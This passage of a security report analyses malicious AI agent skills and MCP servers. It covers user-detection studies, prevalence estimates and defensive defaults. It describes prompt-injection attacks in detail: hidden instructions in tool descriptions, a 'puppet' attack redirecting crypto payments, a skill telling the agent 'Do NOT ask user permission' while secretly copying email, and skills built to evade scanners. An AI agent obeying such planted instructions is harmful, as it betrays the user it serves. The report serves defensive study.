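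Scores varied more than guessing would explain, though. If all 20 people had named four servers at random, three or four would have found none, and the chance of anyone finding all four would have been only 3 per cent. A few participants could probably tell the servers apart, while many others either could not or named very few. Expertise seems to explain part of the difference. The six participants with a security role found 13 of a possible 24 (54 per cent), and the other 14 found 10 of 56 (18 per cent). But one of the six, a developer with three to five years' experience, found none.

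Song and colleagues do not report how many servers each person named as malicious or how often people named a harmless one. Someone who named all 13 would have scored four out of four, so the scores can't show whether the security specialists were better at telling malicious servers from harmless ones or just more willing to call a server malicious.

The study also had only 20 participants, so the true share of people who would choose a malicious server could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths. Participants knew that the servers were not for real use, so they had nothing to lose. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and research institutes, then asked participants to recommend others, and all but two participants already knew something about MCP. Song and colleagues expect ordinary users to do worse, and the two participants with no experience in software or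 AI both scored zero.

### What the participants said

In interviews afterwards, 19 of the 20 participants said they had little confidence in their answers. Fourteen had relied mainly on reading the source code, where they looked for file access, outside connections and disguised commands, the usual signs of malware. Even participants with security experience knew little about attacks through tool descriptions. Three people had asked a language model to check the code. It found suspicious functions in two of the attacks, but one participant said it misclassified the instructions in another as an ordinary tool description.

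At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and a registry's security assurances made them more trusting and less watchful. Sixteen thought the registries should be responsible for keeping malicious servers out. But at least one registry labelled the researchers' own malicious test server as safe.

Nine participants said that after the first few uses they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely, and five habitually switched on automatic approval. One of the nine, the person who had found all four malicious servers, checked the first couple of times but would "then find it troublesome and just approve everything by default". This suggests that people who can recognise an attack do not always look for one. The approval rates that Anthropic recorded among Claude Code users suggest the same.

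### When nobody mentions security

No newer test of the same task appears to have been published, but two studies from 2026 examined related tasks. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, planted instructions for leaking private files in README files, which explain how to install and use software. Fifteen people at a European university, mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds, reviewed three files each. The researchers asked them to mark any sentence that needed clarifying, revising or removing, without mentioning security.

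None of the 15 participants identified the planted instructions. In 24 of the 45 reviews they noted nothing abnormal, in 18 they objected only to grammar or phrasing, and in three they expressed a vague unease about something other than the attack. They had been asked to improve the wording, so they would naturally have focused on that. The study therefore shows that readers rarely notice such an attack when they aren't looking for one, but not what they would find if they were. With only 15 participants, it also can't rule out that one reader in six would notice.

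*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the second study, tested whether people notice an attack that has already succeeded. The researchers secretly compromised AI agents, had 303 people work with them, and then asked the participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something and 2.7 per cent correctly described the attack.

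One of the nine tasks involved a poisoned tool, whose description contained instructions to inflate some travel prices so that the agent would recommend a preferred company. Of the people with the disclaimer, 7.9 per cent noticed. In another task, a coding agent recommended a malicious Python package. About 8 per cent of general users noticed, but none of the IT professionals did. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and assumed it had worked honestly.

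A pop-up alert about suspicious agent output raised the overall detection rate to 25 per cent, so most people still missed the attack. The gain is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. The alert also depended on the software first flagging the output as suspicious. People who install a malicious extension are therefore unlikely to discover it during use.

### Five kinds of attack

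Depending on the attack, people may fail to recognise a malicious extension because they overlook the signs or because there are none to see. Song and colleagues used a different attack in each of their four malicious servers, and ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites are a fifth type.

| Attack | How it works | What is visible at installation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake prerequisite | The set-up instructions require a second program, which is malware | The request, in plain words |
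| Hidden instruction | The agent reads and follows text that the user does not normally see | Nothing on the normal page, but the text is in the raw file or the full tool description |
| Interference with other tools | One extension's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool | The description, if the user opens it in full |
| Change after approval | The publisher adds the attack in a later update | Nothing malicious, though the update method may be visible |
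| Poisoned outside content | The extension fetches a web page that contains instructions for the agent | That the extension fetches something, but not what it will fetch later |

Interference with other tools, which Song and colleagues call a puppet attack, is the least familiar of these. Suppose a user has a trustworthy server for sending cryptocurrency and then installs a second server for something else. In the second server's description, the attacker has written that all transfers must go through a "privacy proxy" at an address that belongs to the attacker. The agent reads both descriptions together, so it follows this instruction the next time the user asks it to send money. It uses the trusted tool to pay the attacker, and the user would find nothing wrong with that tool by inspecting it.

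### Signs a layperson could learn

A fake prerequisite asks the user or agent to install a fake dependency first. It is the easiest attack to recognise, because it can't work unless one of them reads the request and acts on it. It appeared in 607 of the 703 real examples (86 per cent) in *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners.

The share is lower in other collections. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classifies 34 of 82 hidden malicious skills (41 per cent) as malicious installers. One of them posed as a coding assistant and told users to download a "driver package", a request that seems reasonable because people are used to installing drivers for devices such as printers. Large campaigns that reuse one trick make up much of such counts, so a rule about prerequisites would be much less useful if the next large campaign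 used a different trick.

The rule also takes some judgement to apply, because harmless skills often require other software too. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, 2026) lists some signs of a suspicious download, such as an unknown website, a GitHub file from an unfamiliar user, or a password-protected ZIP archive. Anyone can learn to spot a password-protected archive, but people can't judge whether a website or GitHub user is trustworthy unless they know which ones the real product uses.

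Some malicious skills contain plain-English instructions that even people who can't read code could recognise as alarming. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe an email skill that instructed the agent to copy messages secretly to an attacker. The file told the agent "Do NOT ask user permission" and not to mention the extra recipient in conversation. Across the 157 malicious skills they studied, 84 per cent of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md and only 8.5 per cent in executable code. However, many of those elements were technical commands that a layperson who opened the file might not recognise as harmful.

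Other signs that people are often told to look for are less reliable. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists unnecessary access, vague or exaggerated descriptions and the lack of a public track record, and recommends a tool that checks for them automatically. ClawHavoc's listings were long and specific, so checking for vague or exaggerated descriptions would not have caught them.

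An extension can appear to have a track record that belongs to the collection it is in. The security company AIR built a harmless test skill for designing web pages and got it accepted into a collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). The skill then appeared to have 36,000 stars of its own.

Broad access is also a poor sign of malice, because legitimate extensions may request it too. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites work by Koc and colleagues on 67,453 skill versions, which found that a skill with risky powers may be legitimate in context. For example, a skill that manages email has to read email. Similarly, nearly all popular browser extensions requested access to every website.

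Names don't help either. In Liu and colleagues' collection, a skill called math-calculator opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand and contained the same reassurance that the user's credentials were never transmitted. Liu and colleagues also say that file size is no guide, but their evidence for this is weak. They found no link between a malicious skill's size and the number of harmful elements in it, which doesn't tell us whether malicious skills differ in size from harmless ones.

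Malicious extensions are also harder to recognise because ordinary listings leave out so much. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) examined the SKILL.md files of 878 cybersecurity skills and found that only 19 per cent showed signs of including an example task, a sample or an expected result. Users who rarely see such details are unlikely to find it odd when a malicious skill omits them.

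### Signs only a code reader could find

Liu and colleagues found a presentation skill that copied a legitimate one almost exactly. The original had 484 lines and the copy had 487. The extra lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. Someone who read all of SKILL.md would have seen a sensible-looking backup step. To find the attack, they would have had to read and understand the script, or compare the skill with the original.

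Of the 157 malicious skills, 115 (73 per cent) did something that their documentation gave no reason to expect, most often connecting to an address it never mentioned. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing what a skill does with what its documentation promises. They observed the skills' behaviour by running them in isolated environments, which few people would do before installing a skill. Only 15 of the skills had disguised code, so a reader with the right training could have understood the code in most of them.

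Checking a skill properly takes a lot of work. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises users to read SKILL.md, the scripts, every other file the skill refers to and every outside link, and to compare each one with the skill's stated purpose. Attackers can make this comparison harder by giving each harmful action a legitimate-sounding reason. *MalSkillBench* gives the examples of credential theft described as "authentication setup" and file collection described as "context synchronization". Someone who can read code can see that a script opens the file where keys are stored, but still has to decide whether the skill has a good reason to open it.

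Hidden instructions take less expertise to spot than other attacks in this group, because a layperson could learn to open SKILL.md in a plain text editor and read its HTML comments. However, they would have to do this for every skill, and few malicious skills contain hidden text.

MCP servers have a similar weakness. Song and colleagues explain that an application may show the user a simplified version of a tool's description while the model receives all of it, so an attacker can put malicious instructions below an honest summary. In one of their examples, the description of a tool for looking up a cryptocurrency's price included text instructing the model to reduce the price by 10 per cent, supposedly to protect users from losing money. A user could find this text by reading the server's code, but only if they knew that a description can contain an attack. Most of Song's participants did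 read code, but the group as a whole still did no better than guessing.

### Signs that do not yet exist

Even an expert who reads every line can't find an attack that the publisher adds later. AIR's test skill, for example, told the agent to install a design tool by following the instructions on a linked page. The page held genuine documentation until enough people had installed the skill, and then AIR replaced it with instructions to download and run a script. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. That figure comes from a company launching its own skill marketplace, but the attack would work even if the figure were wrong.

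The only clue at installation was the linked address, which used the name of a Google product but did not belong to Google. A user who knew the real address could have noticed, but the skill was aimed at marketers and designers with no reason to know it. An attacker who controlled a respected website would not have left this clue.

Users can sometimes see from an extension's instructions that it may change after they install it. Snyk's researchers describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that ran every few hours. Its instructions had the agent check for a new version and overwrite its copy. Nothing suggests that Moltbook's operators meant harm, but anyone who installed the skill had effectively agreed to whatever the operators published later. A layperson could learn to recognise such an instruction as a risk, but could not tell from it whether the publisher was honest.

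Poisoned outside content leaves the user with a similar problem. If a skill summarises discussions on a public forum, an attacker unconnected to the skill can post instructions there for any agent that reads them. Snyk's researchers found that 17.7 per cent of ClawHub's skills fetched third-party content, compared with 54 per cent of confirmed malicious skills. Fetching content is therefore a weak warning sign, but a user who avoided skills that do it would give up about one skill in six, including nearly everything that searches the web, and would still miss almost half of the malicious ones.

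Better labels could give people more information about an extension. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that skill authors list every file and network operation a skill may perform. If a calculator skill listed network access, even a layperson might wonder why. At present such fields are optional and some applications ignore them, so an attacker can leave them blank or lie. The paper also proposes tying a user's approval to a fingerprint of the skill's exact contents, so that any change would cancel the approval. This would make an update visible, though the user would still have to judge whether it was harmful. It would not reveal a change to an outside web page, since the skill's own files would not change.

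### How common malicious skills are

When a user suspects that a listing is malicious, the chance that they are right depends partly on what share of listings are malicious. Estimates of that share vary widely.

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the files for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys to see whether it tried to steal them. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the total. The registries later removed all 157.

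That figure is a minimum. Each test run was limited to 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer or needed a particular trigger would have passed. The researchers examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 93 per cent contained triggers the tests had not activated. They did not establish that all of these skills were malicious, but if they were, the malicious share would be about 4 per cent. The researchers also did not run the 94,000 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

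Snyk's audit of different registries gives a higher figure. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and by 3 February 2026 had confirmed malicious payloads in 76 of them (1.9 per cent). This is also a minimum, because their scanner reported at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4 per cent) and they had not had time to review everything it flagged. They counted a malicious skill again if someone republished it under another name.

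Koi's audit of ClawHub at about the same time found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12 per cent. Much of the gap between this and Snyk's 1.9 per cent is probably due to how many suspicious skills each team had reviewed, since the 534 skills Snyk flagged could include Koi's 341. The low figure from Liu and colleagues is for registries that collected skills from public GitHub projects, whereas attackers had uploaded hundreds of skills directly to ClawHub.

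All three figures describe the first weeks of 2026, and the registries have grown since. When Liu and colleagues later repeated their count, they found 12.6 times as many skills. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* says that one registry, skills.sh, now lists more than a million.

### What a suspicion is worth

Suppose a user looks at 1,000 listings, of which 19 (1.9 per cent) are malicious. If the user recognises 30 per cent of the malicious listings, roughly the rate in Song's study, that makes about 6 correct alarms. If the user also wrongly suspects 10 per cent of the 981 harmless listings, that adds about 98 false alarms. Only about 6 of the 104 alarms are then correct.

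The user's approval isn't very informative either. About 13 malicious skills pass the inspection along with 883 harmless ones, so a skill that passes has a 1.5 per cent chance of being malicious, compared with 1.9 per cent before the inspection.

The result depends heavily on how common malicious listings are, so the table uses the three published estimates of this, keeping the detection rate at 30 per cent and the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent.

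| Share of listings that are malicious | Correct alarms per 1,000 listings | False alarms per 1,000 listings | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 0.5 | 100 | 1 in 209 |
| 1.9% (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) | 6 | 98 | 1 in 18 |
| 12% (Koi) | 36 | 88 | 2 in 7 |

The assumed 10 per cent false-alarm rate may be too low. If each of Song's participants named exactly four servers, they made 57 false accusations out of a possible 180, or 32 per cent. They would then have suspected harmless servers about as often as malicious ones, so their suspicions would not have helped to distinguish the two.

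Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. At a prevalence of 1.9 per cent, if the detection rate doubled to 60 per cent, about one alarm in ten would be correct. If the false-alarm rate instead fell from 10 to 1 per cent, more than one in three would be correct, though the user would still miss most malicious skills. A narrow rule, such as checking for suspicious downloads, may therefore be more useful than general wariness. Snyk's scanner flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9 per cent of ClawHub's skills, including all 76 confirmed malicious ones. At least one in six of those flags was therefore correct, though a person applying the same rule would make mistakes that a scanner would not.

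Software scanners can also raise many false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner, in its default configuration, caught 91 per cent of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. If 1.9 per cent of all skills were malicious, about one in 32 of its alarms would be correct. The researchers' own system caught 85 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged five harmless ones, so about one in six of its alarms would be correct at the same prevalence.

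A false alarm about a skill usually does little harm. But a person whose suspicions are wrong 17 times out of 18 has little reason to keep acting on them, especially if nobody confirms the one that was right.

These calculations assume that people are equally likely to install any listing, but most people probably install popular skills. Snyk's scanner found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. If most installations are of skills like those, far fewer than 1.9 per cent of installations are malicious. But attackers can inflate download counts, and they concentrate on particular subjects. In *MalSkillBench*, 247 of the 703 malicious skills targeted cryptocurrency users, so someone searching for a trading tool may face a much higher risk than someone who wants to format a document. Nobody has published the share of installations that are malicious, which users would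 need to judge their risk.

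## What technical defaults can and cannot prevent

If people rarely recognise a malicious extension, they need protections that work when nobody suspects anything. Two protections against phishing already work this way. Security keys and passkeys protect a login even after an employee falls for a fake page, and Microsoft Office now blocks a kind of program that attackers used to hide in emailed documents.

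### Logins that a deceived user cannot give away

A password works for anyone who knows it, so someone who types theirs into a fake login page has given away the account. A one-time code adds less protection than it seems to, because the fake page can ask for the code too, and the attacker can use it before it expires.

With a passkey, the user has nothing to type. During setup, the user's device creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the website. At each login, the site sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The browser passes the site's web address to the device, which uses only the key it created for that address. A fake site has a different address, so the device has no key for it, however convincing the page looks. A security key is a small physical device that does the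 same job.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saw this work in July 2022. Within a minute, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's login page. The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for automatic blocking to catch it. Three employees entered their correct passwords, which the attackers tried on the real login page. But all of the company's applications also required a physical key, and Cloudflare (2022) found that none of its systems had been compromised. Three failures among 76 people would look like a good result in a phishing exercise, but without the keys, one stolen password would probably have been enough to let the attackers in.

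Google has data on many more accounts. In a year-long study, codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks but only 76 per cent of targeted ones, according to Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99 per cent of bulk attacks and 90 per cent of targeted ones. No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the study. People who choose security keys may be unusually careful, and Thomas and Moscicki do not say how many there were. But Google has also reported a result for its whole workforce, which includes careless people. It told a journalist that it had seen no account takeovers among its 85,000 employees since it introduced keys in early 2017, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals how it stopped phishing attacks for good*.

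Stronger login checks can also lock out legitimate users. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind Google's figures, studied 1.2 million legitimate users who faced an extra check. At first, 52 per cent failed to sign in, though 97 per cent got in within a short period.

Many organisations avoid such trouble by also keeping the old sign-in method. In the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026), a survey by the industry group behind passkeys, 57 per cent of organisations that had deployed passkeys still relied mainly on sign-in methods that phishing can defeat. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* shows the risk of keeping passwords. A fake login page for the trading app Robinhood copied the real page's passkey button but could still steal any password a user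 typed.

Passkeys also don't stop malware. The fake Cloudflare page would have offered a remote-control program to anyone who completed the login. Nobody reached that step, and Cloudflare says other software would have blocked the installation.

### Blocking macros in Office documents

The second precedent, Office macros, is closer to extensions because it involves running a stranger's code. A macro is a small program inside an Office document. For years, a phishing email could carry a fake invoice with instructions to click "Enable Content", and that one click ran the macro.

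In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet. Windows labels downloaded files, and Office blocks macros in files with that label. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that users see a warning that the source is untrusted and a button for more information. Sophos quotes Microsoft as saying that users can no longer enable the macro with one click.

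Attackers quickly began replacing macros with Windows shortcuts and disk images, which are single files that hold other files. Files inside a disk image could escape the label that Microsoft's block on macros depended on. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, the use of macros in the attack campaigns the company tracks fell by about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, according to Proofpoint figures reported by The Record, the use of disk images rose by 150 per cent and that of shortcuts by 1,675 per cent, the latter presumably from a low starting point. Microsoft had announced its plans in October and February, and the block was still reaching users in June, so attackers probably moved partly in anticipation.

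These figures don't count victims, so they show that the block made one method unattractive but not how many infections it prevented. Google and Cloudflare could report on whole classes of account takeover because a passkey checks a simple fact, whether two web addresses match. Macro blocking removes a feature that few readers of emailed documents need. Neither approach carries over neatly to agent extensions, because no simple fact separates a legitimate skill from a malicious one, and people install skills because they want an agent to follow someone else's instructions. The defaults available for extensions each cover part of the problem.

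### Curated registries and employer allowlists

An employer can set the agent to refuse any extension that isn't on an allowlist, a list of extensions that someone has already checked. This would stop most fake prerequisites and many hidden instructions, provided that the reviewers read the files. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), the security company Trail of Bits recommends collections like this over public marketplaces, and it maintains one itself.

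Some registries seem to have done very little checking. In 2025 Song and colleagues submitted a test MCP server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, three of the largest MCP registries. The server posed as a weather service and contained a harmless stand-in for a malicious function. The researchers stated in its documentation that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three registries listed it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

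A scanner that looked only for working malware could reasonably have passed this server, but anyone who read the documentation would have stopped it. The test shows that a listing, or even a safety label, did not mean anyone had read the submission. One server can't show how often these registries miss real attacks, and they may have improved since.

Careful reviewers can still miss flaws in honest extensions. Red Hat describes Hookify, a plug-in from Anthropic's official marketplace for Claude Code. Security researchers found that text planted in a project folder could steer the agent of anyone who opened the project with the plug-in installed. Anthropic replied that this was working as designed, because a user who chooses to trust a folder also trusts the instructions in it.

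Allowlists limit choice and take staff time. ClawHub alone now lists more than 85,000 skills, and an employer might be able to review a few hundred of them. Employees who can't find what they need may look elsewhere, as some Android users did when the official store lacked a feature. People who use agents at home usually have nobody to make a list for them.

### Automated scanning

Registries can't review every submitted skill by hand, so several scan them automatically. Some scanners look for fixed patterns, such as a known malicious address. Others have a language model judge whether a skill's instructions and code fit its stated purpose.

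*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The ranges in the table cover results from the same scanner run with three language models.

| Scanner | Registries that use it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
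| skillspector (NVIDIA) | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8–31.3% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | ClawHub | 12.5–20.2% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | SkillMD | 4.9–11.9% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skill-vetter | None | 5.4–7.6% | 6.3–30.8% |
| skillscan-security (fixed rules) | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |

The best overall result came from skill-vetter, which no registry uses. With its best-performing model, it missed 7.0 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. With another model, it missed slightly fewer malicious skills but flagged 30.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

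Even an imperfect scanner can do much better than a person. Suppose that 1.9 per cent of listings are malicious, as in Snyk's audit, and that Cisco's scanner performs as well on them as in its best result. A skill that passes then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being malicious. The user in the earlier example reduced that chance only to 1.5 per cent. But only about one in 11 of the scanner's alarms would be correct.

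*MalSkillBench* shows a similar trade-off on a larger set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. A scanner from the software company Sentry missed only 1.6 per cent of the malicious skills but flagged 23 per cent of the harmless ones. VirusTotal missed 78 per cent of the malicious skills but flagged only four harmless ones. The kind of attack also matters, as Tencent's scanner caught 99 per cent of attacks written as code but 75 per cent of those written as plain instructions.

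Scores based only on past campaigns can therefore mislead. VirusTotal's detection rate was 66 percentage points higher on skills collected from real registries than on the full set. Most of the registry skills used the same fake-prerequisite trick. If tested only on those skills, VirusTotal would look like an excellent scanner, but it would detect fewer attacks once attackers changed their approach.

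False alarms seem to be more common on real registries than in tests. Yang and colleagues collected about 84,500 of ClawHub's audit reports and found that NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8 per cent of the skills. Even if 12 per cent of ClawHub's skills were malicious, as in Koi's audit, and the scanner caught them all, it would also have advised against about 38 per cent of the non-malicious skills.

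Different scanners also flag different skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh. Together, the scanners flagged 8,402 skills, but 72 per cent of these were flagged by only one scanner, and only 33 were flagged by all five.

Many false alarms arise because honest and malicious skills do similar things. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, 36 per cent of the mistaken findings concerned access to keys, settings or other local data. A scanner blocked one skill that makes phone calls for the user because the skill sent its key to the company that had issued it, which is the normal way to log in to such a service.

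Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by looking at the software project around each skill. They examined 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, and only 15 still looked suspicious in light of the project's documentation and code. Two reviewers then checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all harmless. The method costs about one cent per skill. But an attacker could build a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill, so a good result doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

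In about 80 per cent of the missed attacks that Yang and colleagues analysed for skill-vetter and Tencent's scanner, the scanner had detected the threat but the language model then dismissed it as harmless or irrelevant, so a better list of warning signs would not fix those cases.

These tests also used skills that nobody had adapted to defeat the scanners. Trail of Bits wrote four malicious skills to do that and got past ClawHub's scanning, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Three of the four took less than an hour to devise and build. An attacker can keep testing a skill against a public scanner and publish it only once it passes.

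Trail of Bits' conclusion that the scanners "don't work" is a fair warning about determined attackers but too harsh as a general verdict. Scanners have plenty to find in a campaign like ClawHavoc, which published hundreds of near-copies of one trick. Scanning is also cheap, costing between 0.04 and about 55 cents per skill in Yang and colleagues' tests of scanners that use a language model. Registries therefore have good reason to scan, though a pass doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe.

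### Signatures and fixed versions

A digital signature lets a computer check who published an extension and whether anyone has altered it since. Fixing the version goes further by making the agent refuse any files the user hasn't approved, so the extension can't change after approval unless the user accepts an update.

Distributing a registry's own copies of extensions, as ClawHub does, also makes it much harder for an attacker to reach users by taking over an abandoned project. The registries Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory instead send users to the authors' GitHub pages. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned projects, any of which a stranger could have taken over. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads, though the median was only 25. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out and informed the registries.

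A signature identifies the publisher but can't show that the publisher is honest. The ClawHavoc attackers could have signed all their skills. Pinning a plug-in to one version doesn't control anything outside its files. Red Hat notes that the operator of a remote MCP server can change what the server returns without changing the plug-in that connects to it. Pinning also wouldn't have stopped AIR from replacing the web page in its test.

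The main drawback is delay, because users who pin a version also miss security fixes until someone approves the next one. Publishers have also had to guard their signing keys, but a free system called Sigstore now replaces these keys with short-lived certificates and records each signature in a public log. The main registries for Python and JavaScript packages support it.

### Isolation from the rest of the computer

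A sandbox limits a program to the files and network addresses that someone has allowed. An invoicing skill might get one folder of invoices and no internet access. If the skill contained a password stealer, the malware could not reach browser passwords or cryptocurrency wallets, or send the invoices anywhere.

Isolation works the same way whether the harmful instruction was hidden in the skill, arrived in an update or came from a web page. It covers more kinds of attack than the other defaults, and nobody has to recognise the attack first. But it can't protect whatever is inside the sandbox, so if the agent can send email from there, a malicious skill can too.

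A sandbox around the agent would also not have stopped part of ClawHavoc. The fake prerequisite for Mac users was to paste a command into their own Terminal, where it ran outside the agent. The sandbox would have helped only if the agent had run the command itself.

Stricter sandboxes break more legitimate tools. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's skills for Office documents include a script that lets LibreOffice run in sandboxes that block a feature it needs. Small developers may not write such workarounds, and their users may give the agent more access instead.

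### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit what an extension can do. A calendar skill might be allowed to read appointments but not send email or run commands. If the agent enforced these limits, they would stop many attacks that need an ability unrelated to the extension's purpose.

Enforcement is often incomplete. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw. Under permissive settings, they found 104 flaws that let text in a skill control a sensitive action, such as running a command or reading a private file. Eight of the agents, which accounted for 89 of the flaws, had adjustable approval rules. Under the strictest settings that still allowed the tests to run, 31 of those 89 flaws (35 per cent) remained exploitable. Some actions ran through code that did not check the rules, and the rules did not cover others.

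Strict settings therefore seem to have removed about two thirds of the flaws. The true share could be lower, because in some of those cases the agent did not explicitly block the attack, and a language model may act differently from one run to the next. All the tests used the same model.

Closing these routes entirely would disable useful skills. Wang and colleagues also ran 633 real skills on the agents, and a quarter of the 2,963 runs used the same routes. They did not classify these skills as malicious. An agent has to distinguish commands that serve the user's task from those that do not, which is also difficult for scanners.

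Installed skills also influenced the agents more than other text did. When the researchers pasted the same instructions into an ordinary message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. Some agents include an instruction for the model to read and follow a matching skill, so part of the danger comes from a design choice that developers could change.

Narrow permissions do little to stop one extension from misdirecting another tool that the user trusts, because a payment tool, for example, has to be able to make payments. A rule that allowed payments only to known recipients would help more, but it would interrupt the user whenever they wanted to pay someone new. Each extra approval request also adds to habituation.

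### Keeping credentials out of reach

The closest equivalent to a passkey is to keep the user's keys in a separate program, so that the agent never holds them. That program adds a key to a request only when the request is going to the service that issued the key. The malicious weather skill in Koi's audit copied the file where the agent kept its keys. With this setup, the keys would not have been there.

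Keeping keys in a separate program prevents a malicious skill from stealing them, but the skill could still ask that program to send an email or delete a file through an account the user had connected. Restricting what each key can do and how long it works limits the damage. For example, a key might only allow reading a calendar for the next hour.

The arrangement takes work to set up for each service, and some older services offer only a single key with full access. But it might make scanning more accurate. If legitimate skills no longer had to handle keys, a skill that looked for them would be much more suspicious than it is now.

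### The defaults compared

| Default | What it stops best | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated registry or allowlist | Fake prerequisites and malicious instructions that a reviewer can see | Flaws in honest extensions, poisoned outside content | Less choice, staff time for reviews |
| Automated scanning | Known malware and tricks that attackers reuse | Attacks adapted to the scanner, later changes to outside pages | Warnings about many honest extensions |
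| Signatures and fixed versions | Change after approval, takeover of abandoned projects | Extensions that were malicious from the start, remote servers and web pages | Slower updates, including security repairs |
| Isolation | Theft of files outside the sandbox, by any method | Misuse of connected accounts, commands the user runs elsewhere | Tools that cannot reach what they need |
| Narrow permissions | Actions unrelated to the extension's purpose | Misuse of permitted actions, gaps in enforcement | Interruptions, broken extensions |
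| Credentials out of reach | Theft of keys | Misuse of accounts while they are connected | Set-up for each service |

The last four defaults are least effective against fake prerequisites that users run themselves, because the harm happens outside the agent. Allowlists and scanning can remove the listing before a user runs anything. They help less against attacks that arrive after installation, where isolation, permissions and separate storage of keys matter most.

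### What agents and registries do now

Few of these protections seem to be automatic for someone who installs an extension today. According to Red Hat, as of August 2026 plug-ins for Claude Code run outside any sandbox, with all of the user's permissions. The marketplace has no central vetting or code signing, and a user who reinstalls a plug-in gets the newest version. Anthropic did make its automatic check on commands the default that month. The check runs without the user noticing, but it examines what the agent is about to do, not the plug-in itself. Anthropic also lets organisations manage plug-ins for their users in its Cowork and web products.

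Wang and colleagues report that OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs bundled with an installed skill run without an approval prompt. Three of the 11 agents they examined had no adjustable approval rules.

Registries differ even more:

- ClawHub hosts its skills itself and runs several scanners. It accepts only certain file types, which keeps ready-made programs and archives out of its packages. Trail of Bits praises this rule because it removes many possible attacks without making skills less useful. The programs in ClawHavoc came from other websites, however, so the rule would not have kept them out.
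- Skills.sh shows results from three outside scanners. It requires no login from publishers and adds a skill to its index when someone downloads it with the site's tool.
- SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files, runs no scanner, and neither does skills.rest, according to Yang and colleagues.

Registries that scan skills often display the result and leave the decision to the user. A warning label works only if the user reads and believes it, so it is not a technical default. Many people probably won't do so after seeing labels on nearly half of all skills.

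### When people switch protections off

Users can disable many of these defaults, and an attacker with a good pretext can persuade them to. The attacker could claim in a listing that a skill needs full access "for first-time setup", much as the ClawHavoc attackers claimed that their skills needed a helper program. Some participants in Song and colleagues' study used automatic approval without any attacker asking them to.

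How much this matters depends on who can switch the protection off and how easily. Before 2022, an attacker needed the recipient to click only once to run a macro. Now the recipient has to find and change a setting, so the lure must include instructions. These make it look odder, and fewer people follow them to the end. At Cloudflare, the three deceived employees could not sign in without a key, so an attacker could not have persuaded them to skip it. The attacker would have had to deceive someone who could make exceptions, such as the help desk.

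Employers can get close to this for extensions by locking the agent's settings on work computers. At home, the person who installs an extension also controls the settings, and no default can fully protect someone who follows an attacker's instructions to turn it off. Defaults can still protect the many people who never change their settings.

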